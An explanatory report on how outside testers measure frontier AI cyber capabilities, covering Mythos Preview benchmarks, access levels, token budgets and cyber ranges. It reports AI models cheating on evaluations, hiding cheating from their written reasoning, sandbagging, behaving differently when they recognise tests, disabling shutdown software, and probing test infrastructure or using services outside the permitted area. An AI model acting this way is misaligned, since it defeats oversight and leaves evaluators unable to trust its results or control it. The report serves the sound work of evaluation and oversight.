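An attacker who can try again may not need a high success rate. At 11% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a roughly 70% chance of at least one success. That calculation assumes that failed attempts carry no penalty, as on AISI's ranges. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack.

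### Two checkpoints with one name

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos from the "April" version, which Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's members on 7 April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, and the April version was much stronger. Confusion between the two partly explains why people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, since anyone who had seen only the early scores could reasonably conclude that it was not.

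Anthropic's system card added to the confusion by putting the company's own results beside those of outside cyber testers, who had an early, weaker version of the model. The in-house results come from the final version unless otherwise noted. AISI also published its first results under the name Mythos Preview, and explained only in a later post that a newer checkpoint had done better. AISI could choose the tasks, token budget and scoring, but it had to rely on Anthropic for the checkpoint.

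The card's summary of outside cyber tests is also easy to misread because it does not name the testers. It says the model completed a company network test for the first time and failed an industrial one. This closely matches AISI's account, although the card estimates that the company network would take an expert over 10 hours, and AISI estimates 20. If AISI was the tester, the card and AISI's post describe the same tests, and the card is not a second confirmation. The card also reports that, in a harder test, Mythos Preview found no new way to break out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, a failure that AISI's post omits.

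### How much better is it at exploiting flaws?

Epoch AI combined public results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. The best scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend would have reached about seven months later. The 90% interval for that lead is 3 to 13 months, so the model was very probably ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

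Much of the evidence for Mythos's lead comes from four tests. AISI ran the one on its cyber ranges, and Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the other three, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mythos Preview and other models on ExploitBench, which a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd built. The benchmark uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Google's Chrome. A program scores each exploit on 16 abilities that it might give an attacker, up to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview reached that top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it on any flaw with the benchmark's own scaffold, though one reached it on two flaws with a private scaffold.

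Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's builders, who verified them. One builder, Seunghyun Lee, recognised an attack plan that he had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. The model had carried out this plan with no public description of the technique to copy. Lee's judgment is more informative than a score alone because he knew the flaw well and could examine the exploit.

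ExploitGym is larger, with 898 patched flaws. Researchers at universities and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy built it, with contributions from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main test allows two hours per flaw and turns off some standard defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15. The builders estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit, so Epoch puts Mythos Preview's success rate at about 27% of the exploitable flaws, rather than 17% of all 898. Anthropic ran both models here as well, so the Max Planck Society's researchers probably did not operate Mythos Preview themselves, a point the society's two accounts had left unclear.

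SCONE-bench measures how much money a model can steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Anthropic developed it with MATS, an outside research programme, and the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Epoch's estimate is therefore an outside calculation that depends heavily on tests the developer ran. Epoch had tested Mythos Preview before release, as part of Anthropic's assessment of how well the model could do AI research, but for the cyber review it used scores as others had reported them. The automatic scoring and the check by ExploitBench's builders make a false result on that benchmark unlikely. UK AISI's own tests also support the finding that the model was a large advance, and the institute later counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. The seven-month figure has less independent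 support than this general finding.

### How much better is it at finding them?

Epoch could not find an unsaturated benchmark for spotting vulnerabilities in source code, so it used public vulnerability records from 21 notable organisations. The number of high-severity and critical flaws in those records was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and an equally large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. To determine whether the increase came from a better model or a larger search, a tester would have to give both models the same code and the same budget.

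Companies with access mostly praised Mythos. According to Epoch, Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though Mythos had not found any entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch warns against treating such partners as neutral, because Anthropic gave them free credits.

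The blog page *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) records that the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, was less impressed. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation. The developer signed a contract, waited for weeks and then agreed to have someone who already had access scan curl and send a report instead.

The report, which arrived on 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost all of these were real.

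curl's developer saw no evidence that Mythos was significantly better than earlier AI tools at finding flaws, but allowed that it might do better on other software. The earlier tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone before the Mythos scan. Epoch infers that those tools had found everything Mythos would otherwise have found.

That inference may give the earlier tools too much credit, and the scan is a poor guide to how much Mythos Preview could find. About halfway through the same release cycle, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, so the scan probably missed some that other people found. The team received the results of one initial scan and did not choose the prompts or the budget. Anthropic's researchers, by comparison, ran the model a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total, to find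 the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, of the security firm AISLE, argues that small, cheap models can recover much of the analysis that Anthropic presented as remarkable. AISLE has a commercial interest in this argument because it runs its own system for finding flaws with a variety of models. Fort gave eight models the function containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted it. The smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of eight worked out the whole chain of errors.

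Fort gave the small models the relevant function and explained how it received data from the network, so they did not have to search for anything. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the full project and pointed each run at one file. The essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* also raises this objection, and Fort writes that the experiments do not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

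A reader noticed that one small model still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after its developers had fixed it. In a follow-up test, Fort gave six models the faulty and fixed versions, three times each. The models flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs but recognised the fixed code as safe in only 6 of 18, and one model accounted for half of those 6. A tool that flags most safe code would overwhelm a software project with false reports.

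Fort's stronger argument is AISLE's own record, which includes 15 published vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL and five in curl. In a reply to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, he separates that record from the small-model experiments and claims that AISLE's full system matches Mythos at finding zero-days and sometimes surpasses it. The record is good evidence that a well-designed system can find serious flaws without Mythos. It does not show how much the model itself contributes, because AISLE and Anthropic used different software, budgets and time periods.

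Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. The curl report only partly fits this conclusion. Its list of ordinary bugs was accurate, but reviewers upheld only one of the five findings listed as confirmed vulnerabilities.

### Who produced each finding

The table sorts the findings by who ran the tests and who set their terms. Anthropic supplied the Mythos Preview checkpoint even for tests that outsiders designed and ran.

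| Source of the finding | Finding | What a reader has to take on trust | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by outsiders | 73% success on expert capture-the-flag tasks | That the checkpoint represents the model partners received | AISI |
| Measured by outsiders | Early checkpoint: The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, 22 of 32 steps on average | The same | AISI |
| Measured by outsiders | Newer checkpoint: The Last Ones in 6 of 10, Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 | The same | AISI |
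| Measured by outsiders | Serious flaws at 21 organisations 142% above the 2025 level in April, 262% in May | That the model, and not extra spending, caused the rise | Epoch AI |
| Measured by outsiders, without Mythos | Eight cheap models spot the FreeBSD flaw in isolated code | That this resembles finding it in a full project | Fort |
| Run by outsiders on developer-chosen terms | One low-severity vulnerability in curl, from five reported | That whoever ran the scan got the most from the model | *curl up 2026 summary* |
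| Measured by outsiders, reported by the developer | Early checkpoint: no new exploit in a patched sandbox | Anthropic's summary of unnamed testers' work | Anthropic |
| Reported by the developer, checked by outsiders | Full code execution on 21 of 41 ExploitBench flaws | That Anthropic ran the tests as described | Cheng and colleagues |
| Reported by the developer | 157 of 898 ExploitGym flaws exploited | Anthropic's running of the tests | Cheng and colleagues |
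| Largely reported by the developer, merged by outsiders | Exploit development about 7 months ahead of trend (3 to 13) | The scores from Anthropic's own runs | Epoch AI |
| Reported by the developer | Thousands of serious zero-days | Anthropic's count, with 198 reports reviewed by its contractors | Carlini and colleagues |
| Reported by the developer | Exploits for newly disclosed flaws within hours | Anthropic's choice of flaws and its timing | Axios |
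| Reported by a partner | As good as elite security researchers | Mozilla's judgment | Epoch AI |

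## What access does an outside tester need?

An outside tester needs more than a connection to some version of a model. UK AISI's first published results for Mythos Preview, for example, were for a weaker checkpoint than the one Anthropic supplied later. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time to test it.

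A shortage of any of these can cause a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous ability the model has, or a false positive, where it wrongly indicates an ability the model lacks.

A capture-the-flag task can produce both false negatives and false positives. If a model needs 30 million tokens to reach the flag and the tester stops it at 10 million, the tester records a false negative. UK AISI came close to a false positive when it accidentally misconfigured a task and made it unsolvable. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. If the model had found the flag there, a scorer that checked only for the flag would have recorded a success.

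A false negative may lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while a false positive may lead it to hold back a useful model or lead defenders to prepare for the wrong attacks.

### The right version of the model

The tester first needs the checkpoint that the developer plans to release, or one very close to it. This conflicts with the need for enough time to test. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change a good deal during a test that lasts several weeks, so a tester who starts early may describe a version that nobody will use. Repeating a few of the most important tests on the final checkpoint would reduce the problem. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

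Outsiders usually take the developer's word that the tested model and the released model are the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check this with statistical signatures, patterns in a model's output that identify it. Other researchers also need the tested checkpoint to remain available so they can repeat the test after the developer updates the model.

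Testing a version without safeguards prevents a different false negative, in which the safeguards hide what the model can do. If the developer removes only the trained refusals or only the separate classifiers, the remaining layer may still hide the model's abilities. OpenAI (2026) reports that UK AISI switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers in its July 2026 cyber-range tests to measure the model's underlying ability. METR received what OpenAI called a "railfree" version. Such set-ups also carry security risks.

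Safeguards can also distort comparisons between models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with closed American ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the safeguards on the public versions of the American models can, so UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those safeguards disabled. A tester still needs the public version to find out what an ordinary user could do with a model.

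Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. Testers can use this text to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, refused, or held back, and whether a success came from cheating. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it did. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the step where it cheated.

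Good access does not guarantee a clear result. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning when it estimated the length of programming tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Excluding the runs with cheating would have discarded data from some of the most informative tasks.

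### Tokens, rate limits and time

Token caps cut off the longest tasks first, and they also affect how fast models appear to improve. According to AISI, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of mid-2026 frontier models on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models from the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher cap, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

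A tester who can pay for more tokens may still be unable to use them, because developers set rate limits, which cap how much text a customer can process in a given time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a full suite of 96 short cyber tasks. Five attempts at each task, capped at 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 24 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 2 million tokens a minute, that would take a little over eight days of continuous running. If four testers shared the limit equally and each ran the full suite this way, each would need more than a month.

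Testers told Axios in July 2026 that some of them had only days to study a model before its release, when they had once had weeks. Researchers often shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they quickly reached their usage caps and could not run large or thorough tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed both problems to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, which forces testers to stay on good terms with them.

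In 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, and seldom have time to design a new test, adapt an old one, build a scaffold suited to the model, or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons.

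A few days of access can be enough for a tester who has already prepared. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range in four days, but it had already spent five months building the range. The short window would have been a much bigger problem if the model had shown an unfamiliar ability that called for a new test.

Rushed testing can also produce false positives, because checking transcripts for cheating takes time. AISI warns that pressure to move quickly may prevent outside evaluators from doing the checks needed for a high-confidence result.

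Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training instead of just before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own safety testing. An outside test just before release would come too late to prevent harm that occurs during development. Earlier testing would need access to several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and the final version could still differ from all of them.

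### What the developer knows about its own model

A model may score well because its training data contained the answers. The Chinese company Z.ai said its GLM-5.2 model ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. But CAISI measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated software-engineering benchmark that the centre had built itself. Irregular had a related problem with the later GLM-5.3, which repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers told it not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

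Information about the training data helps a tester avoid this false positive. Under the scheme Charnock and colleagues propose, a developer could disclose as little as a list of the sensitive topics it included and excluded. It could also share the proportion of sensitive material in the data, or let the tester search the data under supervision. The tester could then check whether the data was likely to contain a published solution. Testers with private tasks, such as UK AISI, need this information less because the model is unlikely to have seen their solutions.

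Information about elicitation, or how to draw out a model's full capabilities, mainly helps testers avoid missing capabilities the model has. Developers know which tools, instructions and settings suit their models, and an outsider may spend much of a short testing period working this out. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for outside assessors. Testers also benefit from seeing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model. If a model declines a task, they can check whether those instructions required it to.

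Access to the developer's own results lets an outside tester compare scores. If the company's score on a similar task is much higher, the tester may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or the company may have scored it generously. To find out which, the tester needs the company's methods, number of attempts and, ideally, transcripts. For an earlier model, METR received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The assurance made a large undisclosed discrepancy between the two sets of findings less likely, but METR could not use it to judge how well OpenAI had designed its tests.

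A tester should ideally finish its own first measurements before seeing the developer's. Otherwise it may stop improving its set-up as soon as the scores match.

### Looking inside the model

With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the replies. The tester may also get the model's reasoning text, several checkpoints or a version with safeguards off, so black-box arrangements vary widely. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals or the ability to train it further on chosen examples. White-box access covers the whole system, including the activations (the numbers a model computes while it works) and the gradients, which show how small changes to the model's weights would alter its output.

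Log-probabilities are one of the simplest grey-box signals. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a particular forbidden answer. A black-box tester would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. A tester with log-probabilities can calculate the chance directly by adding those of the answer's tokens.

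This helps most with short answers. An attack on a cyber range involves many commands and can succeed in different ways, so there is no single answer whose probability the tester could calculate, and the tester still has to run the attack many times.

Further training, or fine-tuning, is more useful for hacking tests. A tester can train a model on examples of the kind of task it has failed or refused. If a small amount of training produces a large improvement, the model probably had much of the ability already. Testing the model after fine-tuning gives a better estimate of what an attacker could get from it, especially if customers will be able to fine-tune it too.

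Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, match testing methods to the access each one needs. Red-teaming requires only black-box access, while a search for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) can use gradients. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights, so deep access does not require the developer to hand them over.

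Most evidence for white-box testing comes from open-weight models. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, so it was unclear how much it would add to a cyber test of a leading closed model.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these components into three access levels. They base the levels on the EU's code, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. Access Level 1 (AL1) is their reading of the minimum under the code, AL2 reflects the most advanced current practice, and AL3 goes beyond it. They acknowledge that other readings are possible.

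Brundage and colleagues instead address how confident the public can be in an auditor's conclusions about a company. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the company's staff, records and computing hardware as well as its models. The table compares the two scales.

| Level | Access to the model | Time | Use | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access to checkpoints and safeguards-off versions, with reasoning text | At least 20 business days | Suits minor updates and models that pose low systemic risk | Charnock and colleagues |
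| AL2 | AL1 plus log-probabilities, sampling controls, classifier responses and fine-tuning | At least 20 business days | Suits releases with a significant jump in ability | Charnock and colleagues |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and full control over fine-tuning | More than 20 business days | Suits step changes in ability, especially if the release depends on the result | Charnock and colleagues |
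| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning text and some internal scores | A few weeks to a few months | Can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Brundage and colleagues |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, with all safeguards removable | Months | Can also detect cherry-picked results and careless safety practice | Brundage and colleagues |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all the company's models | Several years | Can also detect most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Brundage and colleagues |
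| AAL-4 | Inspection of weights, training data and hardware | Continuous | Can also detect deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Brundage and colleagues |

The lowest access level, AL1, includes 20 business days of access and a version of the model with safeguards off, which many testers have not had. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's access to the model itself came close to AL1. Developers have also granted parts of AL2 on separate occasions. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes classifier scores, and OpenAI previously allowed fine-tuning on custom data. Charnock and colleagues consider all of AL2 feasible for the leading companies.

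After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues warn that such an audit can miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation. This is a serious weakness in cyber testing, where strong results have often depended on large token budgets and suitable tools. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and could report whether it had followed its release procedure.

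For a narrow question, such as whether a given checkpoint can take over a given simulated network, AL1 with a generous token budget may be enough. But a government could not use that access to learn whether the company has a stronger, undisclosed model. Answering that requires AAL-3 or AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues thought neither was yet feasible in January 2026. They recommended AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

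### When a model recognises the test

Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. They argue that no tester can try every possible input, so a model may behave differently in a situation the tester did not think of. Another of their arguments has become more pressing since they wrote, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and some then behave differently.

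Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model while it worked. Removing passages that expressed suspicion of being tested raised the model's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester with ordinary black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning, so it could not have run this experiment.

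Outside testers sometimes need more than a model's written reasoning. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal signals and found signs that the model had detected a test in 6.5% of cases, but its text mentioned this in only 0.8%. A tester with only the text would have missed most of these cases. GPT-6 Astra's text mentions suspected testing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and Apollo concluded that this undermined its tests of Astra, according to Transformer.

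Apollo makes its case only for tests of whether a model might deceive people or escape their control, and the argument is much weaker for hacking tests. Evaluators often tell the model that it is taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, but it still has to find and exploit the weakness. A success is therefore good evidence of ability, as long as the tester has ruled out cheating and memorised answers. UK AISI did not need to see inside GPT-6.2 Astra to establish that it could complete Zero Energy.

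A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a model that recognises a test could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo reports that some models have deliberately underperformed on capability tests. If a model does unexpectedly badly, the tester has reason to ask for fine-tuning access or internal signals, since either might reveal a hidden ability. White-box access is therefore most valuable in a cyber test when the developer wants to use a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release.

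Tests of a model's intentions suffer more when the model recognises them, because it may behave well only during tests. The Chinese group Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 model, when warned that shutdown was imminent, disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun used the public connection, with no special access or support from DeepSeek, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

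One cyber test can raise questions about both a model's skill and its behaviour. In UK AISI's tests of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol used real internet accounts and services outside the simulated network while it looked for a way in. Its progress through the network was evidence of skill, and its willingness to go outside the permitted area was evidence of how it behaves. A model that suspected it was being tested might have been more careful.

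Apollo proposes a rule of access parity. If a company's own evaluators used internal signals to test a model, outside evaluators should get equivalent access, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo carries out such tests and would benefit from the rule, but the rule is practical because it would cover new methods without revisions to a list of required access. It would not give outside evaluators access to internal signals if the company had not used them itself.

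### What open weights provide, and what they do not

When a model's weights are open, the developer no longer controls a tester's access. A tester with the weights can keep one version for as long as it likes, train away refusals, read all the reasoning and inspect every internal signal. It sets its own deadline, and only its hardware limits how many tokens it can use. In 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models on local copies of the weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

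Refusals also cause less trouble with open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in UK AISI's tests, but the institute got past this by retrying a few times. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model during a real attack on its systems, after the safeguards on American models blocked its defenders' work. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone’s permission," its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Fortune (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026).

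In November 2026, WIRED reported that Vals AI had directly compared models in two simulated corporate environments it had built. In the first, a model had to enter a company's network through a public website. In the second, it had to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's. A version of GPT-6 Sol available only through OpenAI's restricted Daybreak programme completed about 81% of the objectives. DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

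The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives (about 87%) and DeepSeek completed 21 (about 68%). The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the headline figures as averages over the two scenarios. If both scenarios counted equally, DeepSeek scored about 78% in the easier one and the OpenAI model about 75%. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol.

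Two simulated environments provide limited evidence for a general ranking. The objectives within a network may also depend on one another, because a model that fails to enter the second company cannot complete anything inside it. The test does support the narrower conclusion that a model anyone can download came close to a restricted one on realistic network attacks.

Other tests have produced different estimates of the gap. UK AISI found in July that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. NIST later estimated that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, was about four months behind. Irregular's results suggested a much larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reported that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of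 attempts and its own Mythos in 14%. Others can rerun the GLM-5.3 side of these comparisons because the model's weights are public, but they need Anthropic's permission to check the Mythos figure.

The weights alone leave out much of what a tester would want to know. They do not come with a searchable copy of the training data, so a model may have memorised the answers to existing tests. One solution is to build new ones. The security firm A Security created web applications with planted flaws that no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But the firm rented the model through a hosting provider, and had to specify which provider to use after problems with another. An open-weight model may perform differently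 depending on who runs it and how.

Testers also lack the developer's knowledge of how to get the best performance from the model. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tailor its set-up to them. Developers may also keep earlier checkpoints and their own test results private.

The largest gap in outside testers' access comes before release. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, but they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of its cyber ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. Until an open-weight model's weights are published, testers depend on its developer much as they would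 for a closed model. Afterwards they can test it as thoroughly as they like, but nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded.

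## What expertise, equipment and money does a serious cyber test take?

A tester with full access to a model still needs a task that the model might fail, and such tasks have become hard to find. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts. By the end of 2025 the firm had concluded that these benchmarks were "useless", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Armadin sells automated attack testing, so it has a product to promote, but general-purpose models' scores show the same trend. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and Alex Goryachev notes that OpenAI's previous model scored 78.5%.

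### Why tests wear out

Models improve about as fast as testers can build new tests. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, the length more than doubles in the five months that UK AISI needed to build its Zero Energy range. Designers therefore have to set a test's difficulty for models that don't exist yet. The test can't distinguish between strong models if it's so easy that they all pass on the first day or so hard that every model scores zero.

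Other tests are spoiled when their answers become public. Capture-the-flag competitors publish their solutions, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, and UK AISI commissioned private tasks partly for this reason. Private tasks lack a public contest's record of how many people solved each task and how quickly, so the institute had to find people to attempt them before it could compare models with humans.

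Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers may be training on it. Cisco built an internal test for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them.

Irregular points out that tests based on known vulnerabilities cannot measure whether a model would have discovered the flaws before anyone published them. These tests can still be difficult, because the model may have to set up the software, reach the faulty code and adapt an attack to it. A zero-day can test discovery only until it is disclosed, since later models may have read about it.

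### The skills involved, and who has them

Offensive-security specialists decide what a realistic target looks like, and network engineers have to make it work. Ghanem describes the usual capture-the-flag task as a handful of small Linux systems on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. A realistic range needs firewalls between its parts, several operating systems, monitoring software that could detect an intruder, and information in one part of the network that matters in another. Software can generate ranges, but that last feature is hard to automate. A range that imitates industrial equipment may also need emulated control hardware.

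UK AISI runs its ranges on powerful physical servers, each hosting many simulated computers. This gives its engineers close control of the network, but it also affected the Zero Energy result. The institute had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including the one for stored credentials, because they did not work well on simulated computers nested in this way, according to Help Net Security. Its review also missed the router error that gave the models a better starting position than intended, Diario TI reports. A smaller tester could probably miss such a fault too, since a government institute working with a specialist security firm did.

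Evaluators need machine-learning skill to build the scaffold and to interpret what the model did. UK AISI's specialists sometimes work through a hard task with a model, giving it hints between steps to find out how much help it needs. A model that fails alone but succeeds after one hint is closer to doing the task unaided than one that needs guidance throughout. For hundreds or thousands of automated runs, the institute uses other models to summarise where each attempt got stuck.

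Statisticians help decide how many runs a conclusion needs. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise enough.

Few people have all these skills. Ghanem suspects that many good ranges never get built because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, and thinks this is probably a good thing. The largest market for ready-made ranges is human training. Those products often teach one weakness at a time and offer few wrong paths, so they are poor tests of whether a model can explore a whole network.

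As a result, developers and governments draw on some of the same specialists. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises the firm's ranges to both AI companies and government agencies. In June 2026, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, through which it brings OpenAI's models to its own customers. SpecterOps had also helped build Zero Energy, so one of the range's builders was an OpenAI partner when UK AISI tested OpenAI's models on it that November. The pass-or-fail scoring left little room for favouritism, but the partnership would matter more in a test that relied on SpecterOps' judgment of how well a model had done.

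Intelligence agencies hold another part of the expertise. The NCSC, which reviewed Zero Energy's design, belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. University groups and small non-profits normally have no such agency to help them.

### What Zero Energy measured

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Employees of the fictional company use single sign-on (one login for many services), and administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software monitors individual machines. The password hash that the models had to obtain would give them administrative control of the researchers' Windows systems.

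Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although AISI says it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9 also objects to reports that compare the model's five hours with the humans' five months, because the humans spent those months building the network. A fair comparison would require human experts to attack the network under the same conditions.

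The success counts don't show which of the two Astra models is better. The 95% Wilson interval, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for The Last Ones, runs from about 76% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 and from about 74% to 100% for 11 in 11. The models did differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as the older model and cost about 39% as much. Slater wants new benchmarks to record effort and cost for much the same reason. But both figures depend on OpenAI, since its servers affect how long a run takes and its public prices determine the cost.

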